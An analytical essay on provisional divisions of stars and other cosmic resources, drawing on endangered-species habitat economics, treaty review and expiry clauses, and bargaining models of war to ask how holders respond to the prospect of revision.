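The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South, and the Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to damage its habitat. The restriction starts only when the birds move in, so an owner who cuts the pines before then breaks no law. Under guidelines from 1985, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, without compensation. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, cite estimates that protecting 200 acres cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in forgone timber.

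Lueck and Michael studied over 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina between 1984 and 1990. All of them could have become woodpecker habitat, but some were closer to existing colonies. Owners of the closer plots were more likely to cut their trees, and cut them younger. This is strong evidence that the risk of logging restrictions made owners hurry, because that risk varied from plot to plot under the same law.

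This haste seems to have faded by the 1990s. Lueck and Michael (2004) again found early felling in data from the 1980s but little in data from the 1990s. By then the federal wildlife agency had drafted guidelines that roughly halved the acreage per colony, and in 1995 it began to offer owners protection from further restrictions. These softer rules may explain the change, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. In the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, where the government owns the trees, the Act reduced logging, as intended.

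A warning alone can trigger the rush. According to *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in Reason, a magazine hostile to habitat rules, landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, began felling mature pines as soon as the federal wildlife agency told them it was mapping habitat. In *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?*, List, Margolis and Osgood (2006) estimated that the prospect of such rules brought land development forward by roughly a year. They also found that plots in the habitat lost value when officials published a map of it.

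### Which stars are forests and which are oilfields

Whether a holder that fears revision hurries or holds back depends on how much it would have to build first. It would hurry to burn gas already lifted off a star, because the equipment is in place. It would also hurry to launch loose matter beside a working launcher, because it can quickly send that matter out of the authority's reach.

An intact star is like an undrilled oilfield, in that its holder must invest before extracting any material. Dismantling the star would be a vast project even if it took only thousands of years, so a holder that expects to lose it within a few centuries has little reason to begin. Starlight can be collected much sooner. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, machines finish a swarm of collectors in 31 years, so only a very early review would deter a holder from building one. Once the swarm exists, the holder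 cannot make the star give off light any faster.

Holders who wait do much less harm to a later revision than holders who hurry. If a holder is too nervous to build anything, a Sun-like star loses almost nothing even in a million years, but a stockpile that a nervous holder burns is gone for good. Insecure tenure might therefore help keep stars intact if holders know about it before they build. If the authority announces a review after the lifting equipment is running, the announcement speeds up the burning.

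### Racing for what nobody owns

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) describes settlers who hurry even though none of them has a share to lose. They reach a stopping place and use its resources to build and launch new craft, which fly on to the next. Since nothing travels faster than light, settlers who fall behind can hardly ever catch up. After many rounds, the people at the frontier are descended from those who launched soonest and fastest. Hanson argues that this selection would eventually determine behaviour there, whatever the first settlers wanted.

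The two-period model gives a sense of how strong the pressure is. Suppose *n* parties can all draw on one stock, and afterwards they split what remains equally. Each then keeps only 1/*n* of what it saves, and together they use

*S* / (1 + 1/*n*²)

in the first period. Two parties use 80% and ten use 99%. Sharing the stock with one rival therefore causes exactly as much haste as a 50% risk of losing a stock of one's own, and sharing it with nine rivals causes as much as a 90% risk.

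A race to use a shared stock and a holder's fear of revision can both cause hurry, but they need different remedies. Dividing the stock stops a race if the parties trust the division, because each then keeps everything it saves. Compensation can't stop a race, since no party has a right that could be bought back. A holder that fears a review already has such a right and needs some assurance about what will happen to it. If holders expect constant revision, dividing the resources may do little to slow them down.

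Holding some resources in reserve for later rounds leaves them unowned, so holders may race to claim those instead. Forethought proposes putting machine guardians aboard every probe. These would block launches that broke rules against racing.

### Ways to keep shares open without causing haste

Most remedies require someone to know how much fuel a holder has left, which is hard to measure from another star. Waste heat gives a rough idea of how much fuel a holder is burning, but a holder can hide it. Measuring the system's mass from afar hardly helps, because fusion removes less than 1% of the fuel's mass. It is even harder to see what the holder uses the energy for. As Forethought point out, computers running blissful minds probably look much the same from space as computers running copies of one particular person. The guardians Forethought propose would inspect such things on site, if people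 could trust them.

Compensating holders removes their reason to hurry in the model, but it may also defeat the purpose of the revision. A government on Earth can pay a landowner in money. But if an authority takes a star from a mistaken value system and replaces it with something equally useful elsewhere, that value system can do as much as before. The exchange helps only if the two sides want different things. A holder that wants planets left wild might be just as happy with a dim red dwarf, while a claimant that wants computing power would much prefer a star like the Sun. A distant holder can also claim compensation for fuel it has secretly burned.

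**Credit for resources left intact** requires less of the authority. Safe Harbor, the protection that the wildlife agency began to offer in 1995, includes a version of this for woodpeckers. According to News From The States, officials count the birds on a property, and the owner agrees to maintain at least that number. If more birds move in, the owner may remove the trees they use after giving 60 days' notice, so that officials can try to relocate the birds. Owners can therefore let their pines grow old without risking new restrictions.

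The authority could end up with more of a star's fuel by promising to let a holder that loses the review keep a quarter of what is left. In the two-period model with *q* at 50%, the holder then uses 64% of the fuel and leaves 36%. The authority takes three-quarters of the remainder, or 27% of the original stock, compared with 20% if it were to take everything left. With *q* at 90%, it gets 17% instead of 1%.

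This works without much observation from afar, because the parties divide whatever is there. But someone has to be on site to divide it, and a holder that expects them can hide fuel or ship it away before they arrive.

**Metered use** limits burning directly, by capping it or charging for each unit. A strict form lets holders live on starlight but not touch the stock. The main difficulty is that if the authority punishes overuse by taking the share, a holder that already expects to lose it has little to fear. Distance makes enforcement even harder by delaying detection. If a holder burns 1% of its original stock each century, an observer 10,000 light-years away sees the first extra heat just as the last fuel runs out.

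Long notice gives holders time to earn back what they build, so it helps most with resources that, like oil, require construction before they can be used. It is riskier when fuel is ready to burn. Suppose half of all holders will lose their shares, and the authority names them before the first period. They use everything, leaving nothing to transfer, while the others relax and use 50%. Without notice, every holder would have used 80%, so the authority would have had something to transfer. Notice is safe only if it is short compared with the time a holder needs to use up its stock. A century's warning does little harm if the holder can burn only 1% in that time, but a distant authority may not know how fast the holder can burn.

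In *Depreciating Licenses* (2022), Glen Weyl and Anthony Lee Zhang proposed **depreciating licences** for resources such as radio spectrum and fishing rights. The holder names the price at which it would give up its licence, regularly pays the authority a fixed percentage of that price, and must sell to anyone who offers that much. In effect, part of the licence keeps lapsing and the holder keeps buying it back. Naming a higher price raises the fee but makes a sale less likely.

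Suppose a star is worth 100 to its holder, and one possible buyer is equally likely to value it at anything from 0 to 200. Without a fee, the holder does best by asking 150. A buyer who values the star at 120 then goes without it, although they would make better use of it than the holder. With a fee of 10%, the best price falls to 140, and with a fee of 50% it falls to 100, which is what the star is worth to the holder.

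The fee also weakens the incentive to save, but only mildly. Under a 10% fee, a holder that states the true value of its savings keeps 90% of that value, whether or not it sells. In the two-period model, it would use 55% of its resources before the review, compared with 80% if it faced an even chance of losing the rest without compensation.

For stars, the fee would have to be very low. If it were 10% a year, saved fuel would lose nearly all its value to the holder within a century, so a holder planning for a million years would burn it at once. A fee that takes a tenth of the value over a million years would be about one part in ten million a year. The licences also move stars to whoever pays most, who may not have better values than the current holder.

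Self-assessed prices also depend on the threat that a buyer will turn up. If the nearest buyer is thousands of light-years away, the price they see is thousands of years old, and they need at least as long again to take possession. A holder could name a low price to save on the fee and still have time to burn the fuel before anyone arrived.

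## Expiry dates, review conferences and rights to renegotiate

Whether a holder expects to lose its share depends partly on the rules for review that the division's founders wrote. The founders have to settle what triggers a review, who decides, how large a majority the deciders need, and what happens if they can't agree. This *default* often determines the result.

### What happens if nobody agrees

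Suppose a hundred delegates review a division, and any decision takes a two-thirds majority, or 67 votes. Sixty want to keep the present shares and forty want to change them. Neither side has 67 votes, so the outcome depends on the default. The shares continue if it takes 67 votes to end them, and lapse if it takes 67 votes to renew them.

More generally, let *s* be the fraction of delegates who want to keep the shares and *t* the fraction needed to pass a decision. With a continuing default, the shares survive if *s* > 1 − *t*. With a lapsing default, they survive only if *s* ≥ *t*. Under simple majority rule, the two tests are nearly the same. Under a two-thirds rule, they give different results whenever support is between one third and two thirds. If decisions must be unanimous, the default determines the outcome whenever delegates disagree.

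Shares that expire unless renewed have an advantage over long distances. If the founders write an expiry date into a probe's instructions, nobody has to send a later order to end the share. Only a renewal has to be sent. For a holder in Andromeda, the authority must decide on renewal at least 2.5 million years before the date, because a signal takes that long to arrive. The founders also have to name who gets the stars after a share expires. Otherwise the stars will belong to nobody, and the scramble the founders wanted to avoid will begin with the old holder already in place.

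A date or an event can trigger a review. A date is easy to check, but it may come before anyone has learned anything new. An event, such as the discovery of which artificial minds can suffer, comes at the right time, but whoever announces that it has happened controls whether and when the review starts.

The clauses below all reached their review dates.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | If they don't agree |
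|---|---|---|---|
| Intelsat's interim agreement (1964) | A report due by 1969, then a conference | Member governments | The interim terms continue |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years in force | A majority of member states | Unclear, but ending the treaty is not among the options |
| US income tax cuts (2017) | End of 2025 | Congress and the president | Most of the old rules return |
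| US surveillance under Section 702 (2008) | A new date at each renewal | Congress and the president | The power lapses, but existing court approvals run on |
| US Constitution's protection of the slave trade (1787) | 1808 | Nobody, since it ends by itself | Congress may ban the trade |

### A rule of reauthorisation, and a model that lacked one

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorisation after a set time, such as 20 years. He thinks this especially suits questions that people are not yet wise enough to settle, including how to use space resources. The limit could also be set in "subjective" time, so that a law expires after a certain amount of computation. This would bring the review forward if thinking sped up. But a holder of resources that runs its own computers could postpone the review by running them slowly,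 and one that put its minds to sleep until the universe cooled might never reach it.

MacAskill cites Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that every constitution and every law should expire after 19 years. Jefferson wanted no generation to bind the next, and he calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in roughly that time. Minds that live for millions of years would have no such natural interval. Madison replied that if all laws expired, most property rights would expire with them, and people who wanted the old rights back would fight those who wanted new ones. He preferred to treat silence as consent, so that laws would stay in force unless repealed.

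MacAskill's example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes, and its share could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined. In return for a quick agreement on terms that favoured it, the United States promised to renegotiate later. MacAskill thinks this promise helped persuade other countries to join.

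The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), required a committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months of the report. Members were to aim for a replacement by January 1970, but the interim agreement would stay in force until the replacement took effect. Intelsat's default was the opposite of the one MacAskill recommends.

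The renegotiation still succeeded, three years late. Governments agreed a new text in May 1971, and it took effect in February 1973. The text capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it. The United States could probably have stalled for longer, but it wanted a worldwide system with willing partners. A holder that can meet its needs from its own star has much less need of partners. The original treaty also required any replacement to safeguard members' existing investments, so the revision changed who controlled a shared business without taking anyone's investment.

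### A 25-year treaty that became permanent

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states that have them promise to pursue disarmament. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* describes how the treaty came to have a time limit. The first American and Soviet drafts had none, but America's European allies objected. West German officials feared that the treaty would hold back their industry, and an Italian delegate warned against imprisoning future generations in an "iron corset". Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with a right to leave at the end of each term on six months' notice. The Soviets rejected this exit as too easy.

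The compromise was a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more further fixed periods. The people who insist on a review date can't know who will want to use it, and by the time of the conference the two sides had changed. The European allies, reassured by American security guarantees, supported permanence. The opposition came from non-aligned countries, which wanted to keep up the pressure on the nuclear powers because they thought those powers had done too little to disarm.

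Some critics suggested rolling extensions of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under a "green-light" extension, each new period would need a fresh vote, whereas under a "red-light" extension, it would begin unless a majority voted to stop it. In May 1995 the members' conference adopted neither and made the treaty permanent. It held no formal vote because a majority was clearly in favour. In exchange, the sceptics got a stronger review process, a set of disarmament principles and a resolution on the Middle East. Members still hold review conferences, and the treaty stayed in force when those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document.

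A review that can make a division permanent is risky for anyone who wants it to stay open to revision. After each renewal for a fixed term, the next review could still choose permanence, which would end the reviews. If each review has a 20% chance of making the division permanent, the chance that it is still open to revision after ten reviews is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With one review every thousand years, ten reviews take only 10,000 years. The founders could exclude permanence from the options, although later delegates with enough power might add it.

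### Expiry dates in American law

In 2017, Congress cut income taxes for individuals until the end of 2025 and cut the corporate tax rate with no end date. The expiry date was mainly a way around a budget rule. Under the procedure that lets the Senate pass a tax bill with a simple majority, the bill may not add to deficits beyond the period the budget covers, usually ten years.

If Congress had done nothing, most households would have faced higher taxes in 2026. In July 2025, it made most of the individual tax cuts permanent, with the vice president breaking a tie in the Senate. After eight years, the temporary cuts had become the norm, and the Senate measured the cost of extending them against the tax rates people were already paying. By that measure, the extension appeared to cost nothing.

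An arrangement that lapses unless renewed can still give its opponents leverage. When earlier tax cuts expired at the end of 2012, Congress kept them for most people but let the top rate go back up for the highest earners. Supporters could not keep all the cuts just by blocking a vote.

Surveillance powers have had more reviews. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Congress first passed it in 2008 and, according to Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves on national security*, renewed it before every deadline for nearly two decades. Privacy advocates quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) complain that agencies used a temporary counterterrorism power for cybersecurity and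 against drug trafficking. But the deadlines gave critics regular chances to demand changes, and the two-year renewal in 2024 included some reforms.

Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reported that an attempt to renew Section 702 of the act for five years failed in April 2026, and Congress extended it by ten days instead. Congress later postponed the expiry again. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, a housing official without national security experience, as temporary head of the intelligence agencies. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* reported that Democrats refused to extend the law while Pulte was due to take over. It lapsed on 12 June.

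After years of argument about warrants, the surveillance law lapsed because of a quarrel over an appointment. The lapse changed little at first. A court approves the surveillance for up to a year at a time, and *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that collection may continue without the law until the current approval runs out in March 2027. Companies still have to hand over data, though some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this in court.

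Founders of a division might want a similar grace period, so that a failed vote does not immediately cut off power to a star's inhabitants. But a holder that lost its claim could use that time to burn whatever fuel it could reach.

### A protection that did end

The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. It also forbade any amendment to that clause before then. In March 1807 Congress passed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed.

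The default favoured opponents of the slave trade. Its constitutional protection expired without a vote, and extending it would have required two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Opponents needed only an ordinary law to ban the trade, and by then they had many allies. Almost every state had already banned imports, and slaveholders in Virginia, who sold people to planters farther south, gained when the foreign supply stopped.

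South Carolina reopened its ports to the slave trade at the end of 1803, and ships brought roughly 40,000 captives there before the 1808 deadline. Madison had warned the drafters that allowing the trade for twenty years would do all the harm anyone could fear from it.

The deadline also applied only to imports. It did not free anyone already enslaved. The enslaved population of the United States grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to almost 4 million in 1860, and it took a civil war to end slavery. A similar clause could stop a holder from claiming more stars after a certain date, but the holder would keep those it already had.

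### What states usually write into treaties

These cases are a poor sample because they are famous. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has collected a better one. *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) describes 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, dating from 1925 to 2004 and covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. One group of researchers recorded the problems each agreement had to solve and a separate group recorded its clauses, so that neither group could adjust its answers to match the other's.

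States set an end date for most of their agreements. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's book, reports one in just over half of environmental agreements and over 80% of economic ones. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that states are more likely to set an end date when the future is uncertain and when they dislike risk, and less likely when doing so is burdensome. An end date also seems to make agreement easier. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate, perhaps because parties bargain harder over terms they expect to live with forever.

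Her best example of shares that moved is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant positions, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas would expire. Exporters changed them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and over that period Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%.

This is good evidence that states find end dates useful, but weaker evidence that reviews redistribute much. The sample contains only agreements that states managed to conclude, and it records what they wrote but not what they later gave up. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009) counts an extended agreement as the same agreement and a renegotiated one as new, so the number of agreements with end dates doesn't show how often states changed their terms.

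Coffee quotas were also unusually easy to revise because each covered a share of future exports. Brazil lost some later sales but kept its plantations. Starlight is similar because a star releases it gradually, but reassigning the star itself, with its fuel and inhabitants, would be more like transferring territory.

### Boundaries that outlive their treaties

International law exempts territory from its usual rules on change. In 1955, France, which then ruled Chad, signed a treaty of friendship with Libya that recognised the frontiers defined in a list of earlier agreements. The treaty required consultations about revision after ten years, and after an initial term of 20 years either side could end it with a year's notice. Libya later occupied the Aouzou strip in northern Chad, claimed a much larger area, and argued that the two countries had never had an agreed boundary.

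In 1994, the International Court of Justice ruled for Chad by 16 votes to 1. The judges found that the 1955 treaty had fixed the boundary, and that a boundary set by treaty remains even if the treaty ends, unless the two countries agree to move it. Libya withdrew from the strip within four months, with United Nations observers present.

Article 62 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties includes a similar exception. It lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, if the old circumstances were an essential basis for their consent, and if the change radically transforms what they still have to do. A state cannot use this exception to leave a treaty that establishes a boundary.

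An attempt to reopen a division of the stars because people had since learned more about ethics would fail for two reasons. The division would set boundaries, and its founders would have foreseen the learning, since they made the division provisional because of it.

The exception exists because uncertain borders make war more likely, and this might be just as true between stars. Founders who want shares to end would therefore have to say that the assignment itself expires, not only the agreement that made it. They could grant each holder the use of a region for a fixed term, as states have done with leases of territory, instead of drawing permanent boundaries.

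### Deals that work only if they bind

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some agreements are valuable only if the parties cannot reopen them. For example, a homeowner and an insurer can both gain from signing an insurance contract before a fire, but not if the insurer can renegotiate after the house burns down.

In the essay's main example, the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining enough power from advanced AI to take nearly everything. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. The gamble is therefore worth as much to each side as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would guarantee 5,000. Both would accept an even split unless one had more than about a 92% chance of winning.

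Waiting reduces the gain from a deal. To measure this gain, Forethought finds the guaranteed amount of resources that each side would value as much as the gamble. It then subtracts both amounts from the total. The gain is 98% of the total when the odds are even, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when that chance is 99%. News that could move the chance up or down by equal amounts lowers the gain on average. If the chance moves from 90% to 85%, the gain rises to 75% of the total, and if it moves to 95%, the gain falls to 37%. The average of those two gains is 56%, which is less than the original 60%. Once everyone knows who has won, the winner has no selfish reason to share.

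The same logic applies to moral questions. In another of Forethought's examples, Ava and Ben each hold 50 units, and the total view of population ethics has a 10% chance of being right. Ava thinks her resources would do 100 times as much good if it is, while Ben values his equally either way. So Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the total view proves right, and she promises him 6 of hers if it doesn't. Ben's expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4 units, and the good that Ava expects to do nearly doubles. But if the total view proves right, Ben will have nothing and will want to reopen the deal, and Ava won't agree to the deal in the first place if she expects him to succeed.

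The argument is strongest against an unlimited right to reopen. How much damage a limited right does can be worked out from the example of the two powers. Suppose they split the resources evenly, and at a later review the stronger one can take a fraction *r* of the weaker one's share. If each is equally likely to be the stronger, the split is worth as much to each of them in advance as a guaranteed

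5,000 × √(1 − *r*²) units.

| Part of the weaker side's share that a review can move | Guaranteed amount worth the same to each side |
|---|---|
| None | 5,000 |
| 10% | 4,975 |
| 50% | 4,330 |
| 90% | 2,179 |
| All but one unit | 100 |

A review that can move half of a share therefore leaves each side with only 13% less value than a fully binding deal would, even if power alone decides the result. If moral knowledge decided the result, with a 50% chance of learning which side was right, the right view's expected share would rise from 0.5 to 0.625. A cap on what any review can move keeps most of the insurance the deal provides and much of the room for correction. Forethought suggests a related limit, under which nobody could stake more than, say, 10% of their future resources in early deals.

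These figures depend on how much each side dislikes risk. A binding split has no insurance value for a side that values a second galaxy as much as the first, because that side values a guaranteed half the same as a 50% chance of everything. It may still want the deal as a way to avoid a war.

Forethought's argument counts against full renegotiation on a fixed date. The organization considers an agreement that covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years, with new talks near the end of that period. It worries that the new terms would reflect the parties' strength at that time, and that both sides would race to be strong by then. But it also notes that the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, and that the treaty might not have been signed without this provision. Members have been able to call for that review since 1991, but none has. Because the treaty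 continues unless members act, the right to a review gave signatories some reassurance without putting the whole agreement at risk on a set date.

The argument doesn't rule out several other kinds of clause. Parties can always change terms by unanimous agreement. They can hold back some resources for later rounds, since an early deal can't insure anyone's claim to resources it doesn't cover. They can also write the revision into the deal itself, as Ava and Ben do, by stating beforehand how each discovery would change the shares. Ben has then agreed to the change in advance, and Ava needs no one's consent when the answer arrives. Such a clause needs an arbiter to decide which view was right, and Forethought suggests an AI model that both sides have agreed to trust. It also covers only the discoveries that the founders thought of.

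Forethought propose letting a later arbiter void a deal over a mistake that nobody anticipated, if one party had seriously misjudged the deal given what people could have known when they signed. This would protect someone who sold a galaxy without understanding what it was, but not someone who understood the bet and lost. The deal would also stand if a whole civilisation had made a moral error that nobody at the time could have recognised. Forethought also suggest limiting early deals to ownership and leaving the use of resources to separate rules. A later ban on some cruel practice could then apply to every holder, and nobody would have to renegotiate who owns what.

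## Why a shift in power decides what a renegotiation produces

A review clause can set a date for renegotiation, an arbiter and the majority needed to approve changes, but a side that expects to gain more by fighting can ignore it. If no outsider can enforce the deal, the new terms have to give each side at least as much as it could expect to win by force. A side that has grown stronger since the first division can therefore demand more, regardless of what people have learned about ethics in the meantime.

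### What each side could get by fighting

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so if they agree on how it would probably end, they can both do better by settling. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) used a simple bargaining model to examine why they sometimes fight anyway. Suppose A and B are dividing resources worth 1 in total. In a war, A would win everything with probability *p*, and each side would lose *c* from the fighting. A can therefore expect *p* − *c* from a war, and B 1 − *p* − *c*. So A accepts no share below *p* − *c*, and B accepts no split that gives A more than *p* + *c*. Both sides prefer any split that gives A a share between those limits to a war.

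Suppose A and B agree on equal halves when they are evenly matched, and a war would cost each of them 0.05. By the time of the review, A's chance of winning has risen to 0.8, so A now accepts nothing below 0.75. Even if everyone has learned that B's values are right, this can only affect where A's share falls between 0.75 and 0.85. The resources can change hands without a war because B knows how one would probably end.

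If each side would lose 0.4 from the fighting itself, the smallest share A would accept is only 0.4. A already has more, so it gains nothing by attacking, and the old split survives.

| Cost of war to each side | Least A accepts when *p* = 0.8 | Chance of winning above which A would fight for more than half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | Never |

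A high cost of war protects a division from correction as well as from shifts in power. If A's half ought to go to B and A refuses to give it up, B has to take it by force. With *p* back at 0.5 and a cost of 0.4, B can expect only 0.1 from a war, so it keeps the half it has. If settled stars are as hard to capture as MacAskill and Millidge think, a mistaken division of them will be protected in the same way.

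This protection covers only what someone already holds. If a region is unsettled, A can move in and leave B to choose between accepting the loss and starting a war. In one of Fearon's models, the rising side takes as much as the other will tolerate. A high cost of war then helps A. At *p* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.4, B's expected payoff from fighting is negative, so it would give up the whole region. Whoever moves first could therefore take the resources that the founders held back for later rounds, even if every occupied star stays with its owner.

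Fearon measures *c* relative to what a side would gain by winning. A value system that needs only a few galaxies has a high *c* even if its fleet takes few resources to build, because it has little use for more. Dislike of risk has a similar effect. If each side values resources by their square root, A would accept a guaranteed 64% of the resources in place of an 80% chance of getting them all, even if *c* were zero. Persuasion can also raise *c*, because a holder that comes to share its rival's values gains less by keeping resources from that rival.

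### Why the stronger side cannot promise restraint

If A and B both know that A will be stronger later, they might agree now that A won't use its advantage. Both could prefer this to a war, but once A is stronger, it will do better by breaking the agreement. A's inability to bind itself in advance is called a *commitment problem*.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) analyses shifts in power with a model in which war destroys some of the resources. Suppose war destroys 10% of them and A's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8. If B attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 of the resources. If it waits, A will insist on at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which leaves B at most 0.28. If both sides care mostly about the long run, B does better to attack at once, even though an equal split would give each side more than a war. If war destroyed 40% of the resources, B could expect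 0.3 from attacking and up to 0.52 from waiting, so it would wait.

For patient sides, B attacks if

*D*(1 − *d*) > *d*,

where *D* is the rise in A's chance of winning. The left side is how much more A will soon be able to secure by force, and the right side is what peace saves. With a rise of 0.3, B attacks if war would destroy less than about 23% of the resources.

Fearon writes that a declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, and B could fear this even without expecting an invasion. He applies this to 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war, but doubts that it caused the war by itself.

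A provisional division can create the same fear. If B expects to be weaker at the review, it has a reason to act before then. Declaring the division permanent would not remove the danger, since A could reopen it anyway.

The resources may also be a source of power. A star that B gives up in a small, justified correction can power A's launchers at the next review. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, which refused partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. According to Fearon, both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed.

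Powell shows that transfers need not cause war if each changes the balance of power only slightly. The weaker side keeps conceding because each new demand is just small enough to accept. War becomes likely when one transfer causes a large jump in power, as when a mountain pass changes hands. In his version of the model, the jump has to be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or about 11 percentage points if war destroys 10% of the resources. Transferring a star with the region's only large launcher might shift power that much, but transferring an ordinary red dwarf probably would not.

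### When the stronger side is right only half the time

By the earlier formula, a review driven by power alone leaves the right view's expected share at 0.5, but that share is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the review gives 0.75 to whichever side is stronger. If strength is unrelated to being right, the right view gets 0.75 half the time and 0.25 the other half, so the standard deviation of its share rises from zero to 0.25.

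For a value system with diminishing returns, this gamble is worse than no review. If value rises with the square root of resources, the gamble is worth 3.4% less on average than a guaranteed half. The stronger side would have to be right about 57% of the time to make up for the added risk. These figures leave out the resources both sides use to become stronger before the review.

The stronger side might be somewhat more likely to be right, since people who reason well about facts may both build better machines and notice more of their moral mistakes. But some values make their holders less powerful. A holder that wants most planets left wild builds fewer factories than one that wants to convert everything into computers. If the stronger side is right 40% of the time, the review lowers the right view's expected share to 0.45.

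### What could change the balance before a review

Growth is the simplest cause of a shift in power. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined resources, and A's resources grow 1% a year relative to B's. If they start equal, A has four times B's resources after about 140 years, and its chance of winning, *p*, reaches 0.8. At 0.1% a year, this takes about 1,400 years. If a review were held after a million years, even tiny differences in growth would have shifted the balance of power by then.

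Early control of the solar system could change the balance of power much faster. MacAskill warns in *How to make the future better* that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could take unowned resources there. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so even one ten-thousandth of its output would be about 100,000 times what Earth receives. Whoever captured much of that output could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. If machines can build a swarm of solar collectors as quickly as Armstrong and Sandberg expect, the shift in power would be enormous and sudden, which is when war is most likely in Powell's model.

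MacAskill suggests delaying large-scale use of space resources, perhaps with rules that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. He also proposes that new space laws require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system. But he notes that the relevant parties don't discuss such rules seriously, presumably because they think rapid expansion is very unlikely in the next few decades.

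A new weapon can shift the balance of power even if neither side grows. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 60% of the time, and each side loses 0.05 by fighting, where the total to be divided is 1. Each side then needs at least 0.55 to prefer peace to a surprise attack, and the total is too small to give both that much. Both would still prefer equal halves to a war if they could trust each other not to strike first. If each side would instead lose 0.15 by fighting, each needs only 0.45, and equal halves are safe again. Fearon doubts that the advantage of striking first is often large enough to cause war by itself, but thinks it can make other disputes more dangerous.

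Alliances and population also affect the balance of power. A third holder that changes sides can leave its former ally with no hope of winning a contest that had been even. A holder that copies digital minds gains workers and soldiers much faster than one that limits their number.

Holders may also disagree about who is stronger. Suppose A thinks it would win a war 80% of the time, B thinks its own chance is 50%, and each expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 5% of the resources. A will then demand at least 75% and B at least 45%, which add up to more than 100%. Talking may not help, because each side gains by exaggerating its strength and may need to keep its plans secret. Before the war of 1904, for example, Japan could not explain to Russia how it expected to win without hurting its own chances. Holders in different star systems would also rely on information about each other that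 is years or centuries old.

### How temporary power becomes permanent

A side that is strong at the first review but expects to be weaker at the second has a reason to change the rules while it can. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from political rules, from *de facto* power, which comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise a revolt. They argue that groups with de facto power today try to change the political rules so that they will have de jure power later. Wealth also helps a group get economic rules that keep it wealthy.

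At a review, the stronger side might offer to take 70% of the resources instead of 75% in exchange for a rule that all future changes need unanimous consent. The weaker side may accept because it gets more now, but the stronger side would gain a veto that it would keep even if it became weaker.

Acemoglu and colleagues also describe how such arrangements end. English kings held most of the power until changes in the land market and Atlantic trade enriched landowners and merchants. After the civil war that began in 1642 and the revolution of 1688, England developed limits on royal power and stronger property rights. A veto written into a division is similarly at risk if a rival can later take resources by force with losses it would accept.

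That cost could change greatly over time. While everyone still lives in the solar system, *c* may be low because the parties are close together, so the division will follow their relative strength. Once they have settled different stars, the defender's advantage may make *c* so high that no later shift in power can undo the division.

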